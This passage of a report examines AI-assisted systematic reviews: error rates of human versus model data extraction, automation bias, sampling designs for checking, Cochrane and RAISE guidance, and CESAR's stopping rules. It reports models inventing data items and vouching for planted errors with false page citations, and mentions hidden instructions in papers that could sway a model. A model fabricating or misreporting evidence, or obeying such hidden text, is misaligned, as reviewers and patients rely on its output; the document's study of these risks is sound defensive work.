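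Ma proposes something similar for published research. Authors would publish each paper with a "blueprint", a structured record that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, doing this work once for all later readers. A blueprint could include the origin field. Such labels protect against honest mistakes, such as a colleague finding a file of 1,000 synthetic patients two years later and assuming they are real. They can't stop a forger from writing "observed", so papers from outside still need the trustworthiness checks.

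Synthetic results could also re-enter the literature, where later models would be trained on them and later reviews would cite them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* finds much less direct evidence for this kind of feedback than for the growth in machine-assisted papers. Labelling synthetic results is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

There are reasonable objections to so strict a rule, since researchers have long used modelled numbers, but the labels can accommodate these numbers. Filling in a missing blood pressure is accepted practice, and the imputed value belongs to a real patient, so it adds no one to the count. The Global Burden of Disease Study, one of the most widely used sources in public health, estimates death and illness even for countries with few records. A review can include these figures as modelled estimates, provided that the team doesn't pool them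 with the surveys that went into them, which would count the same people twice.

Another objection is that the rule would label much of the older literature "unknown". The rule would be unworkable if a team had to trace every patient in every trial. But the team can label a trial "observed" if the trial has passed the trustworthiness checks, and change the label if new doubts arise.

The hardest case is a rare disease, where a panel may find only ten patients to ask and be most tempted to fill the gap with synthetic ones. Prediction-powered inference could in principle help most here, but ten patients are too few to measure the model's errors. If the model is wrong about 12% of patients, there is a 28% chance that it will be right about all ten. The formula would then make no correction and give a standard error of about 1.5 points, as if the panel had interviewed 1,000 people. The panel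 should report what the ten patients said and how uncertain the result is, and use the model's answers only to plan a larger survey.

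## Checking by people

Most controls pass the hard cases to a person, who looks up the flagged reference, opens the retraction notice or compares a number with the trial report. The case for relying on that person has four premises:

1. The checker sees the evidence that would reveal the error.
2. The checker has time to look at it.
3. The checker knows enough to recognise the error.
4. The machine's answer doesn't sway the checker.

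If one of these premises is false, errors can stay in a review that people believe has been checked. Data extraction is a good place to test the premises because researchers have measured how often people make errors in it, both with and without a model.

### How often people make mistakes

A model with a human checker doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. It has to do at least as well as the people it replaces, and they make many mistakes. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives these ranges from published studies:

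| Who extracts the data | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 34% to 36% |
| One person, with a second person verifying | 16% to 24% |
| Two people independently | 14% to 16% |

These rates are high partly because some studies counted trivial differences. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study that counted "any small discrepancy from the reference standard" and found a rate of about 30% for one person. Comparing rates within a study is therefore more informative than comparing them across studies.

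In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had 99 postgraduate students copy four numbers from each of up to 20 trial reports. Students working alone got at least one of the four numbers wrong in 60% to 65% of the trials. After they compared forms in pairs and settled their disagreements, 40% to 45% of the trials still had an error. Working in pairs therefore reduced the share of trials with errors by about a third, and Gartlehner's ranges suggest that verification removes a third to a half of errors.

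Independent extraction seems only slightly more accurate than verification. The same paper cites two earlier trials, in which the error rates were 14.5% for independent extraction and 17.7% for verification in one, and 15% and 16% in the other. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, report the larger gap as a risk difference of 21.7%. That must be a relative figure, since the rates differ by only 3.2 percentage points.

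Many of these errors are harmless. Mathes and colleagues describe a check of one Cochrane group's reviews that found errors in half of them, but none of the errors changed a review's conclusions.

### AI-assisted extraction compared with people alone

The best comparison so far is a study within reviews, an experiment run inside real reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) used six ongoing reviews with 63 studies and 9,341 data items. One team extracted the data without AI. On the other team, Claude (versions 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) filled in the form and a person verified it. The last three rows come from Gartlehner's slides.

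| | AI-assisted | People only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (95% CI) | 91.0% (90.4% to 91.6%) | 89.0% (88.3% to 89.6%) |
| Major errors (95% CI) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected. Major errors occurred in about 2.5% of items with both methods. Studies had an average of 148 items, so this amounts to almost four major errors per study.

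The two-point advantage in accuracy is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but errors tend to cluster in confusing papers. Both accuracy figures are probably also too high. Adjudicators checked the paper when the two forms differed, so a mistake that appeared in both could have been counted as correct.

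Newer models have replaced all three versions of Claude. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a June protocol for a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. A better model would leave the checker fewer errors to find, but the number that remain also depends on the four premises.

### Whether the checker sees the evidence

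Checkers often don't look at the evidence available to them. The experts who reviewed the NeurIPS papers, for example, could have found most of the invented citations by searching for the titles.

Omissions are the hardest data extraction errors to see, because a person can check an extracted number against the table it came from but has to search the whole paper to check a blank. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that models usually extract information correctly but leave out key information. Prompts written for the particular data improved the share of information the models found by up to 15%.

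*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that the model gave false answers more often when the source paper didn't report the item. In those cases, the checker has to search the whole paper to confirm that the number isn't there.

One of the trials of verification also tested software that records links from each entry to its place in the paper. The trial gives no reason to expect these links to reduce errors by themselves. Pairs who used the software made errors on 17% of items, compared with 16% for ordinary verification, and took about 20 minutes longer per article. Some of that time probably went into making the links, which a model could do instead.

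### Whether the checker has time

AI assistance usually reduces the time a task takes by 25% to 40%. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the median saving was 41 minutes out of 125. In a pilot described in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took 83 seconds per task with suggestions from LEADS, a model built for this work, and 114 seconds without. Their accuracy was 85% with the suggestions and 80% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 research coordinators extracted information from trial protocols. They took a median of 90 minutes when correcting a sheet that a model had filled in, an hour less than when starting from an empty one.

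The savings are modest because checking takes up much of the time that the model frees. In one of Gartlehner's six reviews, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the AI-assisted method even took longer, at 85 minutes per study compared with 60. A less accurate tool gives the checker more to correct. The tool in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, was right on only 73% of items.

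A manager who allows an hour for a 90-minute check will still get a completed form, but the form won't show which fields the checker skipped.

### Whether the checker knows enough

The evidence is mixed on how much experience helps reviewers. In a study that Mathes and colleagues describe, reviewers with minimal, moderate and substantial experience all had median error rates between 24% and 28%, although the least experienced generally took longer. But the pilot data in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* showed more errors among less experienced people, and in another study experienced methodologists agreed with each other on 61% of trials, compared with 46% for PhD students.

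The results may be mixed because many errors come from inattention or unclear papers, which affect everyone, while others take specific knowledge to catch. In the Cochrane group's reviews, about 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error. A checker who doesn't know the difference could find the number in the paper and approve it. The pooling formula would then give the trial far too much or far too little weight.

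Training doesn't quickly solve the problem either. In *Training as an Intervention to Decrease Medical Record Abstraction Errors Multicenter Studies*, Zozus (2020) reports that only 23% of 69 people learning to extract data from medical records reached the goal of an error rate below about 5% during the training. A review team would do well to give its checkers a few papers with known answers before they start, and to assign the statistical fields to those who answer correctly.

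### Whether the machine's answer sways the checker

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own reading would have given a better answer. Comparing finished forms can't measure it directly, because the forms don't show what the checker would have written without the suggestion. A direct test would randomly give reviewers a correct suggestion, an incorrect one or none for the same field, then count how often they recorded the wrong value. The extraction studies provide only indirect evidence of automation bias.

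The clearest warning sign is in Gartlehner's slides. Even after a person had verified the AI-assisted forms, 0.8% of the items in them were invented. That is about 75 items, compared with about 47 in the forms that people filled in alone. The figures don't show how many invented items the checkers removed, so we can't tell from them how often checkers miss one.

However, the AI-assisted forms had fewer errors overall, which would be surprising if checkers approved whatever they saw. A model's suggestions can also prevent mistakes. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* points out that someone searching many notes alone may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention, while a model can show them information they would have missed.

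*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, a study of a tool that reads eye surgery records, allows a rough estimate of how many machine errors people correct:

| Task | Tool alone | Person using the tool | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, such as the date of surgery | 96.5% correct | 98.9% correct | 69% |
| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 92.6% correct | 95.6% correct | 40% |

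People working without the tool were right 82% of the time, so the tool was clearly worth using. But on the advanced tasks, more than half of the tool's error rate remained. The tasks used medical records rather than trial reports, and the people may have introduced some errors of their own.

When the tool disagreed with the first human review about complications, the tool was right in 78% of cases. A checker who always deferred to it would therefore usually be right, but would accept all of its mistakes. As models improve, deferring will be right more often, and checkers will probably find it harder to stay alert for mistakes.

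### Four ways to check 2,000 fields

Suppose the beta-blocker review has 50 studies with 40 fields each, a model gets 200 of the 2,000 fields wrong, and each check takes a minute. AI-assisted extraction was faster in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, at very roughly half a minute per item. Extracting a number from scratch takes about two minutes, as it did for the students.

| Design | Person's time | Wrong fields that reach the person |
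| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every field | 33 hours 20 minutes | 200 |
| Check a random 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 20 |
| Check only the fields where a second model disagrees | About 3 hours 20 minutes | About 100 |
| Extract everything blind, then compare with the model | About 67 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | All except those where the person makes the same mistake |

The row for disagreements assumes that the second model is as accurate as the first and that the two share half of their errors. The person checking can also miss errors. If they catch half, checking every field takes more than four working days and still leaves 100 mistakes.

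**A random sample** measures the error rate but does little to reduce it. If the checker finds no errors in the 200 sampled fields and misses none, the team can be 95% confident that the other 1,800 contain no more than 28. If the checker misses half of the errors, that limit rises to 58. If the sample contains ten errors, the best estimate for the whole form is 100, with a range from about 50 to 180. Correcting those ten would leave about 90, so the team should check the other 1,800 fields.

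Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't show that any particular number outside the sample is correct. The sample would have a 90% chance of missing Trial A's miscopied standard error, which alone was enough to change the conclusion.

How the team draws the sample matters too. Suppose there are 50 papers with 40 fields each, and the model has misread one paper and got all its fields wrong. Checking five whole papers has a 10% chance of including that paper. Checking four fields from every paper involves the same number of checks and is certain to find the problem, although opening all 50 papers takes longer.

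Checking flagged fields finds about five times as many errors as checking a random sample of the same size. But it misses errors that both models share, so the team also needs to sample the unflagged fields. Screening has a similar problem. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 rank abstracts by how likely they were to belong in Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 ranked some of the studies included in those reviews low, and they concluded that people still have to read every abstract.

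**Blind extraction** is the only one of the four designs that prevents automation bias, because the person writes down an answer before seeing the model's. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, the two reviewers finished their own extraction before consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The software should keep the model's answers locked until the person has finished, since it's tempting to look ahead when a paper is confusing.

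The comparison should be between two separate sets of answers, because asking a model whether a person's form is correct can work very badly. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a form that people had filled in, including wrong dates, swapped columns and random text. The model caught two of about 61 wrong entries and cited page numbers for many of the errors it approved.

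A team can combine the designs so that the most careful checking goes to the fields that affect the conclusion. Suppose eight of the 40 fields are outcome data. Extracting those 400 entries blind takes about 13 hours. Checking roughly 160 flagged entries among the other 1,600, plus a random sample of 160 more, takes about five hours. The total is about 19 hours, plus time to settle disagreements.

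That would still not satisfy Cochrane's two-person rule for outcome data. Adding a second person brings the total to 32 hours, about the same as having one person check every field once. A rapid review, by contrast, often has only one reviewer. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* suggests that AI could improve the quality of such reviews, and one way to do this would be to use a model as the second extractor.

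## What written guidance requires

Cochrane wrote its two-person rule for outcome data with human reviewers in mind. Since 2024, review organisations have been working out what to require when a model does part of a review. Most of their rules build on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis).

### RAISE and its three documents

Thomas (2025) explains in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)* that people kept asking him and other methods researchers which AI tools to use. The researchers had too little evidence to answer, so they wrote recommendations for everyone involved instead. Thomas and Hair report in a 2026 presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, that the group received 164 survey responses, posted one paper in September 2024 and expanded it to three in summer 2025. The group has updated the papers twice since.

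| Document | Main readers | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE 1 | Everyone involved in evidence synthesis | Duties for each role, such as reviewer, tool developer or publisher |
| RAISE 2 | People who build or test tools | How to test a tool at each step of a review, and how to report the test |
| RAISE 3 | Reviewers choosing a tool | How to assess a tool, and which uses are acceptable at present |

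RAISE 1 gives reviewers four duties: stay responsible for the review, report their use of AI, follow legal and ethical standards, and share what they learn. Developers should publish their tests and make clear when their tools work badly.

In RAISE 2, Thomas and Hair's considerations for language models include using separate data to write a prompt and to test it. Hilkenmeier and colleagues used the same records for both in their three-model screening method.

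RAISE is voluntary, and compliance is hard to prove. Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, explains in its guide *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* how its product fits RAISE, but warns that this is only its own interpretation. A team should check any claim on a sales page that a product is "RAISE-compliant".

### The joint position of four organisations

RAISE carries more weight where an organisation adopts it. In November 2025, Cochrane published a joint position with the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, JBI, which covers healthcare, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It applies to anyone who publishes a review with them. Ella Flemyng, who is responsible for research integrity at Cochrane, reduces it to four expectations in an article from June 2026 (Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*):

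1. Reviewers are responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI.
2. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
3. They report their use of AI fully.
4. They use AI with human oversight.

The second expectation puts the burden of proof on the team. The fourth adds little, since Flemyng writes that a team meeting the first three also meets it. Oversight in this sense means that people decide how to use the tool and justify that decision. It doesn't necessarily require anyone to read each output, and someone who does can still miss errors.

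*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) treats AI as one trade-off among many. Reviewers should ask who will use the review and how much error those readers can tolerate. In rapid reviews, for example, one person often screens the abstracts, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Out of 60 relevant studies, that person would miss about eight. Suppose a model that misses 10% of relevant studies also screens the same abstracts, and the team keeps every record that either the person or the model selects. The expected loss falls below one study if their errors are independent, but it falls by less if vague abstracts cause both to miss the same studies.

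Nine of the statement's 13 authors declare that they also wrote RAISE. The statement shows that four major organisations accept RAISE's recommendations, but it isn't an independent assessment of them.

### Assessing a tool

Under RAISE 3, reviewers assess five areas before they use a tool. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and Lenkewitz) lists questions for each area and, separately, reasons not to proceed. The table matches some of those reasons to the areas.

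| Area | Questions | Possible reason to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Does the intended use match the task? Does anyone record the model version and prompts? | Nobody can monitor or audit the outputs |
| Training and test data | Where do the data come from? Do they resemble the review's topic? Are the training and test sets separate? | No published test covers a relevant topic |
| Validation | Can others repeat the published tests? Could performance change over time? | Only the developer has tested the tool |
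| Usability | Does the team have the skills and money? Can it get help? | The developer doesn't answer questions |
| Terms and transparency | Who may reuse uploaded papers? Has the developer disclosed its interests? | The developer trains models on uploads and offers no way to opt out |

The team then uses the tool, uses it with mitigations or doesn't use it. The team needs to weigh these reasons, because treating each one as a ban would exclude some of the more promising tools. CiteAudit's developers, for instance, built the test on which it did so well. Asking the developer can also help. Flemyng reports that some developers published missing information after Cochrane contacted them.

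Language models can't do well in the second area because reviewers know almost nothing about their training data. Flemyng currently recommends proceeding with mitigations for every generative tool. A team must either have people verify the outputs or validate the tool within its own review, even if the tool has done well in other people's reviews.

RAISE 3 also grades types of tool at each stage of a review:

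| Grade | What the team must report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | A brief justification | No generative tool at present |
| Human verification | How people checked the outputs | Drafting text, or translating a search for another database |
| Validation within the review | How the team tested the tool on its own material | Screening, data extraction, quality assessment |
| Exploratory and supplementary | The same | A quick map of the research on a topic |
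| Not acceptable | Nothing, because the team shouldn't use it | |

*Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) gives an example of the fourth grade. A model sorts studies quickly so that researchers and officials can decide what a full review should cover. If nobody has had time to establish the map's accuracy, researchers and officials can use it for that discussion but not as a basis for policy. An unchecked report from a deep research agent probably belongs in the same grade.

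In verification, people check whether the tool's outputs are correct. In validation, the team compares the tool with people on part of the review and, if it does well enough, relies on it for the rest. A tool that is right on 97% of fields might pass validation, but it would still get about 60 of 2,000 fields wrong, and Trial A's standard error could be one of them. Thomas and Hair give data extraction as an example of validation, while Flemyng allows either. A team should do both for numbers that enter the pooled result.

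Flemyng acknowledges that reviewers haven't agreed on what counts as good enough. She advises teams to set their thresholds before testing, as Cochrane has done by setting numerical pass marks for its own study of AI tools.

### What a team must disclose

Flemyng and colleagues require disclosure whenever AI makes or suggests a judgement. This includes deciding whether a study is eligible, extracting a number, rating the certainty of evidence and drafting a plain-language summary. Help with spelling and grammar generally doesn't count. The team should report:

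- the tool's name and version, and the dates of use
- its purpose and the steps it affected
- why its use is justified, including how the team validated it
- any financial or other interest the reviewers have in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations and their likely effect on the review

The team should also publish its prompts, outputs, data and code where practical. It should record the decision to use AI in the protocol, so that readers can compare what the team planned with what it did. The template in Flemyng's 2026 article adds a statement of how people reviewed, verified or overrode the outputs.

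A disclosure for the beta-blocker review might read:

> We used Model X, version 3, from 7 to 18 September 2026 to fill in 32 background fields for each of 50 trials. In a pilot on five trials, it matched two reviewers' agreed answers on 152 of 160 fields. A reviewer then checked every field where a second model gave a different answer, and a random tenth of the others. Model X sometimes left a field blank when the figure appeared only in a table, so our counts of unreported items may be too high. Private investors fund Model X's developer, and none of us has an interest in it.

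Even this much detail may not let anyone repeat the work. *GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can change a model's safety filters, hidden instructions and handling of PDFs without notice, sometimes daily. The version number may stay the same. A team should therefore save the original outputs.

### Bodies that receive the evidence

Companies submit reviews to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) when they want it to recommend a treatment in England. NICE published its position on AI in 2024. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* describes that position as cautious, emphasising transparency, rigour and human supervision. Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's position in writing a similar one, which encourages using AI only where it is appropriate and valuable.

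NICE's position covers the use of AI in generating and reporting evidence, not just in reviews. According to a King's College London library guide that reproduces the position's aims, NICE also wants to help its committee members and outside assessors critique the use of AI. A company should therefore expect questions about its disclosure and keep the records to answer them. The company should also check for a newer version before submitting, since the 2024 position predates both the three-part RAISE and the joint statement.

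More requirements may follow in the United States, where the National Academies, which advise the government on science, are updating their standards for systematic reviews. Thomas and Hair presented RAISE at the Academies in April 2026 (National Academies, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026), and in their slides they proposed the same four expectations for the new standards.

### What GUEST and ARISMA add

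GUEST, a July 2026 preprint, makes 51 recommendations, mainly for software engineering. Of these, 23 change how people conduct reviews and 28 repeat general good practice. Kitchenham and colleagues wrote it after refereeing studies that tested generative AI badly. They cite a review of 29 papers on using language models to select studies. Among the papers that used published reviews as benchmarks, only one chose reviews that could not have been in the model's training data.

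They therefore want teams to test tools inside new reviews, compare them with at least two people, and report all the human effort involved. They also warn against judging screening by accuracy, because if 50 of 1,000 records are relevant, a tool that discards everything is 95% accurate. They prefer a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises missing a relevant study more than keeping an irrelevant one.

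ARISMA, the proposed guideline by Moghaddam and Alipour, is an August 2026 preprint of a paper accepted for a conference. It allows AI only if four conditions hold:

1. The team has defined the task.
2. It has documented the model's inputs, outputs and constraints.
3. It has tested the model against a suitable human reference.
4. People can override the model and remain accountable for every consequential decision.

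The most useful addition is an AI appendix to the protocol. It records the model, version and prompt, how the tool might fail, and when the team will stop using it. Any later change needs a date and a reason. Moghaddam and Alipour also accept generated text only as a draft based on data that people have already verified, never as evidence.

The guidelines differ on whether a model may judge risk of bias. Thomas and Hair's slides allow it after validation within the review. Moghaddam and Alipour also require a comparison with human judgements, but Kitchenham and colleagues would use a model only to check judgements people have already made. One of their reasons is that software engineering has no agreed way to assess many types of study. This reason is weaker for randomised trials, which have an established tool. But hidden instructions in a paper could influence a model's judgement of bias,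 which is a good reason to follow the stricter rule in medicine too.

Neither preprint provides evidence that its rules reduce errors. Kitchenham and colleagues developed GUEST through a literature search and thought experiments, and their first validation compares it with other guidelines. Moghaddam and Alipour consulted 21 experts. Such consultation can reveal gaps and unclear wording, but it can't show that reviews improve.

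### How the guidance handles the eight faults

The middle column of the table covers the joint statement and Flemyng's 2026 article. The right-hand column shows what the reviewer must still get from other standards or decide alone.

| Fault | AI guidance | Left to other standards or the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated reference | Names "fabricated outputs and hallucinations" and requires general verification or validation | Which databases to search, and what to do with a reference that has no match |
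| Unsupported claim | Covers it only under the same general terms | Which claims to check, and what counts as support |
| Superseded source | Doesn't name it | Cochrane requires recent searches, but the reviewer must judge whether an old source still applies |
| Retracted source | Doesn't name it | Cochrane requires reviewers to examine retraction statements and exclude retracted studies |
| Source conflict | Doesn't name it | Meta-analysis and GRADE provide procedures |
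| Missing context | Mentions missed studies, and gives sensitivity thresholds from Cochrane's own study | How to detect cut-off text and lost caveats |
| Misleading document | Doesn't name it | Trustworthiness checks may catch a false trial report, but the reviewer must find a defence against hidden instructions |
| Synthetic data | Doesn't name it | Cochrane's policy on problematic studies covers invented trials, but the reviewer needs a rule for synthetic respondents |

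The two documents give much more guidance on whether a tool works than on whether its sources are sound. A team could therefore assess and validate its tool, disclose everything, and still report a benefit that depends on a retracted trial.

Existing standards still apply, so the AI guidance arguably doesn't need to repeat them. This argument is good for Cochrane reviewers, who must meet those standards anyway, but weaker for a ministry or consulting firm that adopts only the AI guidance. It also doesn't cover hidden instructions.

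### A written control for retracted studies

A team can fill these gaps by writing a separate control for each fault. The control should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it passed. Here is one for retracted studies in the beta-blocker review:

| Part | What the team writes |
| --- | --- |
| Fault | The review relies on a study that a journal has retracted or placed under an expression of concern. |
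| Point in the process | After full-text screening, on the day before the analysis and in the week before publication. The team repeats the check every three months afterwards. |
| Check | Software looks up every report of every included study in that day's Retraction Watch file and in Crossref, by DOI and PubMed number. If a report has neither, the software uses title, author and year. The list includes the trials inside any published review that the team relies on, plus one paper that the team knows to be retracted. A person opens every notice. |
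| Pass mark | The software has checked 100% of the reports and flagged the known retraction, and no notice is awaiting a decision. |
| Action on failure | If the software misses the known retraction or can't check a report, a person searches PubMed and the journals' websites. The team excludes a retracted study, removes it from the model's files, repeats the analysis and regrades the evidence. If the reason was duplicate publication, the team looks for the original report first. For an expression of concern, it runs the analysis with and without the study. If the fault appears after publication, it also updates the review or adds a dated note. |
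| Person responsible | The information specialist runs the search. A reviewer who didn't extract the study's data reads the notices. The lead author approves the result before the analysis starts. |
| Record kept | The date, the data files used, the list of reports checked, every notice and decision, and the pooled result before and after any exclusion. |

The pass mark prevents a team from looking up only each trial's main paper and marking the check as done. The known retraction exposes cases where the software can't read the file but reports no problems. Naming the people responsible forces the team to set aside time for the work.

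For example, if the software flagged Trial A's main report, the record would show why the reviewer excluded the trial and how that changed the pooled result. The lead author would then remove the claim that beta-blockers reduce deaths, because the evidence of a benefit disappears without Trial A.

The same template works for hidden instructions. The check is to compare the file's text with the visible page, and the paper passes if a named reviewer can explain every difference. Otherwise, the reviewer replaces the file, and the team keeps both copies and a note of the hidden text.

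## Testing whether a control works

A team can specify a control fully without knowing whether it catches anything. Many reviewers have the same problem with their automation tools. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they often stopped using them, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

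### Cochrane's study of AI tools

The Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR) tests AI tools inside 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Its design comes from adaptive platform trials, which compared several COVID-19 treatments with one shared control group. Researchers could drop a failing treatment or add a new one without restarting the trial. Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that tests of AI tools need the same flexibility because the results of an ordinary test may be out of date before anyone uses them.

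CESAR covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. For each task, it compares three ways of working:

- conventional, where two trained researchers work independently, as Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, describe
- semi-automated, where people work with an AI tool
- fully automated, where the tool works alone

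Comparing the last two is the closest CESAR comes to testing a control, since they differ mainly in whether a person is involved.

Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane kept 18 after a first screening and showed the nine highest-scoring tools to seven advisers, who removed two that had no public evaluation and ranked the other seven. The top two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, entered the study, and Cochrane holds the other five in reserve. The researchers allocate the two tools by block randomisation, which keeps the groups about equal in size.

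With about 15 reviews, each tool gets seven or eight, so a difference between the two tools' results could come from differences between the reviews. The researchers plan only an exploratory and descriptive analysis. The comparison with conventional work should be more reliable if people also do each task by hand in the same reviews, as the design suggests.

When selecting tools for CESAR, Cochrane excluded agents that carry out several tasks without human oversight and marked down tools that leave users to write their own prompts. CESAR therefore won't show how well deep research agents work, or what happens when a reviewer pastes trial reports into a chatbot.

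CESAR will trace how errors change the pooled results and the certainty ratings, which Gartlehner says nobody has done before. This may be its most useful measurement, because an error rate counts Trial A's miscopied standard error the same as a misspelt author name.

Gartlehner presented the study to the National Academies in April 2026. He disclosed in his slides (*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*) that his employer, RTI International, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He declares no personal ties to either company. Fixed rules for dropping tools reduce the room for favouritism.

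### When CESAR drops a tool

At each interim analysis, a tool has to stay on the right side of two boundaries. Flemyng gives these for June 2026:

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Stop if the limit of its 95% confidence interval is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening: sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Full-text screening: specificity (the share of ineligible studies that the tool excludes) | Below 50% | Below 60% |
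| Extraction: sensitivity | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Extraction: major errors | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The first boundary is the minimum the researchers will accept. The second is the level they are aiming for, and testing of a tool stops if even the most optimistic estimate of its performance is below that level. According to Gartlehner's slides, the sensitivity boundaries come from a survey of what people expect from AI. For screening, three quarters of respondents expected sensitivity above 80%, and three quarters expected it to be below 95%.

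Two imaginary screening tools show how the rule works. A common way to calculate the interval is the Wilson method:

limits = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of eligible studies that the tool found, n is the number of eligible studies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies found | 22 of 25 | 88 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 88% |
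| 95% confidence interval | 70.0% to 95.8% | 80.2% to 93.0% |
| CESAR's rule | Continue | Stop |

Both tools found 88% of the studies in their tests, but only the second tool's test was large enough to show that its true rate is probably below 95%. The first tool's true rate might still be 95% or higher.

This rule makes sense in a platform study, where a tool that continues is tested further. But it would be a bad way to decide whether to trust a tool, because smaller tests are easier to pass. A tool that really finds 85% of eligible studies has a 47% chance of continuing after a test with 25 studies and less than a 6% chance after one with 100. In a test with only five studies, a tool that found four would continue.

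A review team that wants to rely on a tool should look at the lower limit instead. If the team requires a lower limit of at least 80%, the verdicts reverse, and Tool 2 passes with 80.2% while Tool 1 fails with 70.0%.

The rule for major errors is less clear. Flemyng's table and Gartlehner's slides both label the column "upper limit", and neither makes an exception for errors, but the most optimistic estimate of an error rate is the lower limit. Suppose a tool makes 30 major errors in 2,000 fields, a rate of 1.5% with an interval from 1.1% to 2.1%. It would stop if the upper limit counts and continue if the lower limit does. Flemyng's explanation supports using the lower limit, but anyone who borrows the rule should state which limit they mean.

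People working without AI might not pass this test. In the earlier study of Claude in six reviews, the intervals for major errors lay entirely above 2% with and without AI assistance, so both methods would have to stop whichever end of the interval counts. CESAR calls its second boundary a "non-inferiority margin", which in drug trials means the largest acceptable shortfall against the control group. Here the boundary is a fixed number, so the rule could drop a tool that did better than people working without it.

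The boundaries also changed in 2026. In April, Gartlehner's slides had 90% and 98% for extraction sensitivity, and 3% and 2.5% for major errors. Cochrane planned the interim analyses for the middle of the year, so the researchers probably made the change before they saw any results. Changing the boundaries after seeing results would let them choose which tools to keep.

Cochrane was aiming for results in late 2026, and the researchers do not appear to have published any by mid-October.

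### A benchmark with mixed sources

CESAR stops at data extraction. An August 2026 benchmark in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) also covers analysis and synthesis. It uses 244 documents about AI and work: 103 research papers, 81 news items, 30 industry reports and 30 policy briefs. Two experts judged the output of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM without knowing which system had produced it. All four are 2025 systems, and Shafqat and colleagues recommend repeating the benchmark with newer ones.

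No system was best at everything:

| Task | Main result |
| --- | --- |
| Screening | Claude had the highest accuracy (82.8%) and GPT-5 the highest sensitivity (91.8%) |
| Extraction | Over 90% correct for titles and publishers, but up to 40% of author and reference entries were incomplete or wrong |
| Analysis | About 4 out of 5 for summaries of methods and findings, and 2.9 to 3.5 for future directions |
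| Synthesis | GPT-5 and NotebookLM gave the most detailed accounts |

Gemini and NotebookLM screened documents about as accurately as a program that included everything would. Gemini scored 74.2% and NotebookLM 73.8%. The experts kept 183 of the 244 documents, so including everything would score about 75%, or 73% averaged across the four types of source. Shafqat and colleagues also report a specificity of 53.3% for GPT-5 on policy briefs, but they write that it included every brief it should have excluded, which would be a specificity of 0%. The 53.3% may be its accuracy.

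If GPT-5's sensitivity means it found 168 of the 183 relevant documents, the upper limit for that sensitivity is 94.97%. CESAR's rule would drop GPT-5 for missing the cutoff by 0.03 percentage points, but would have kept it if it had found one more document. A team shouldn't read much into a result this close to the cutoff.

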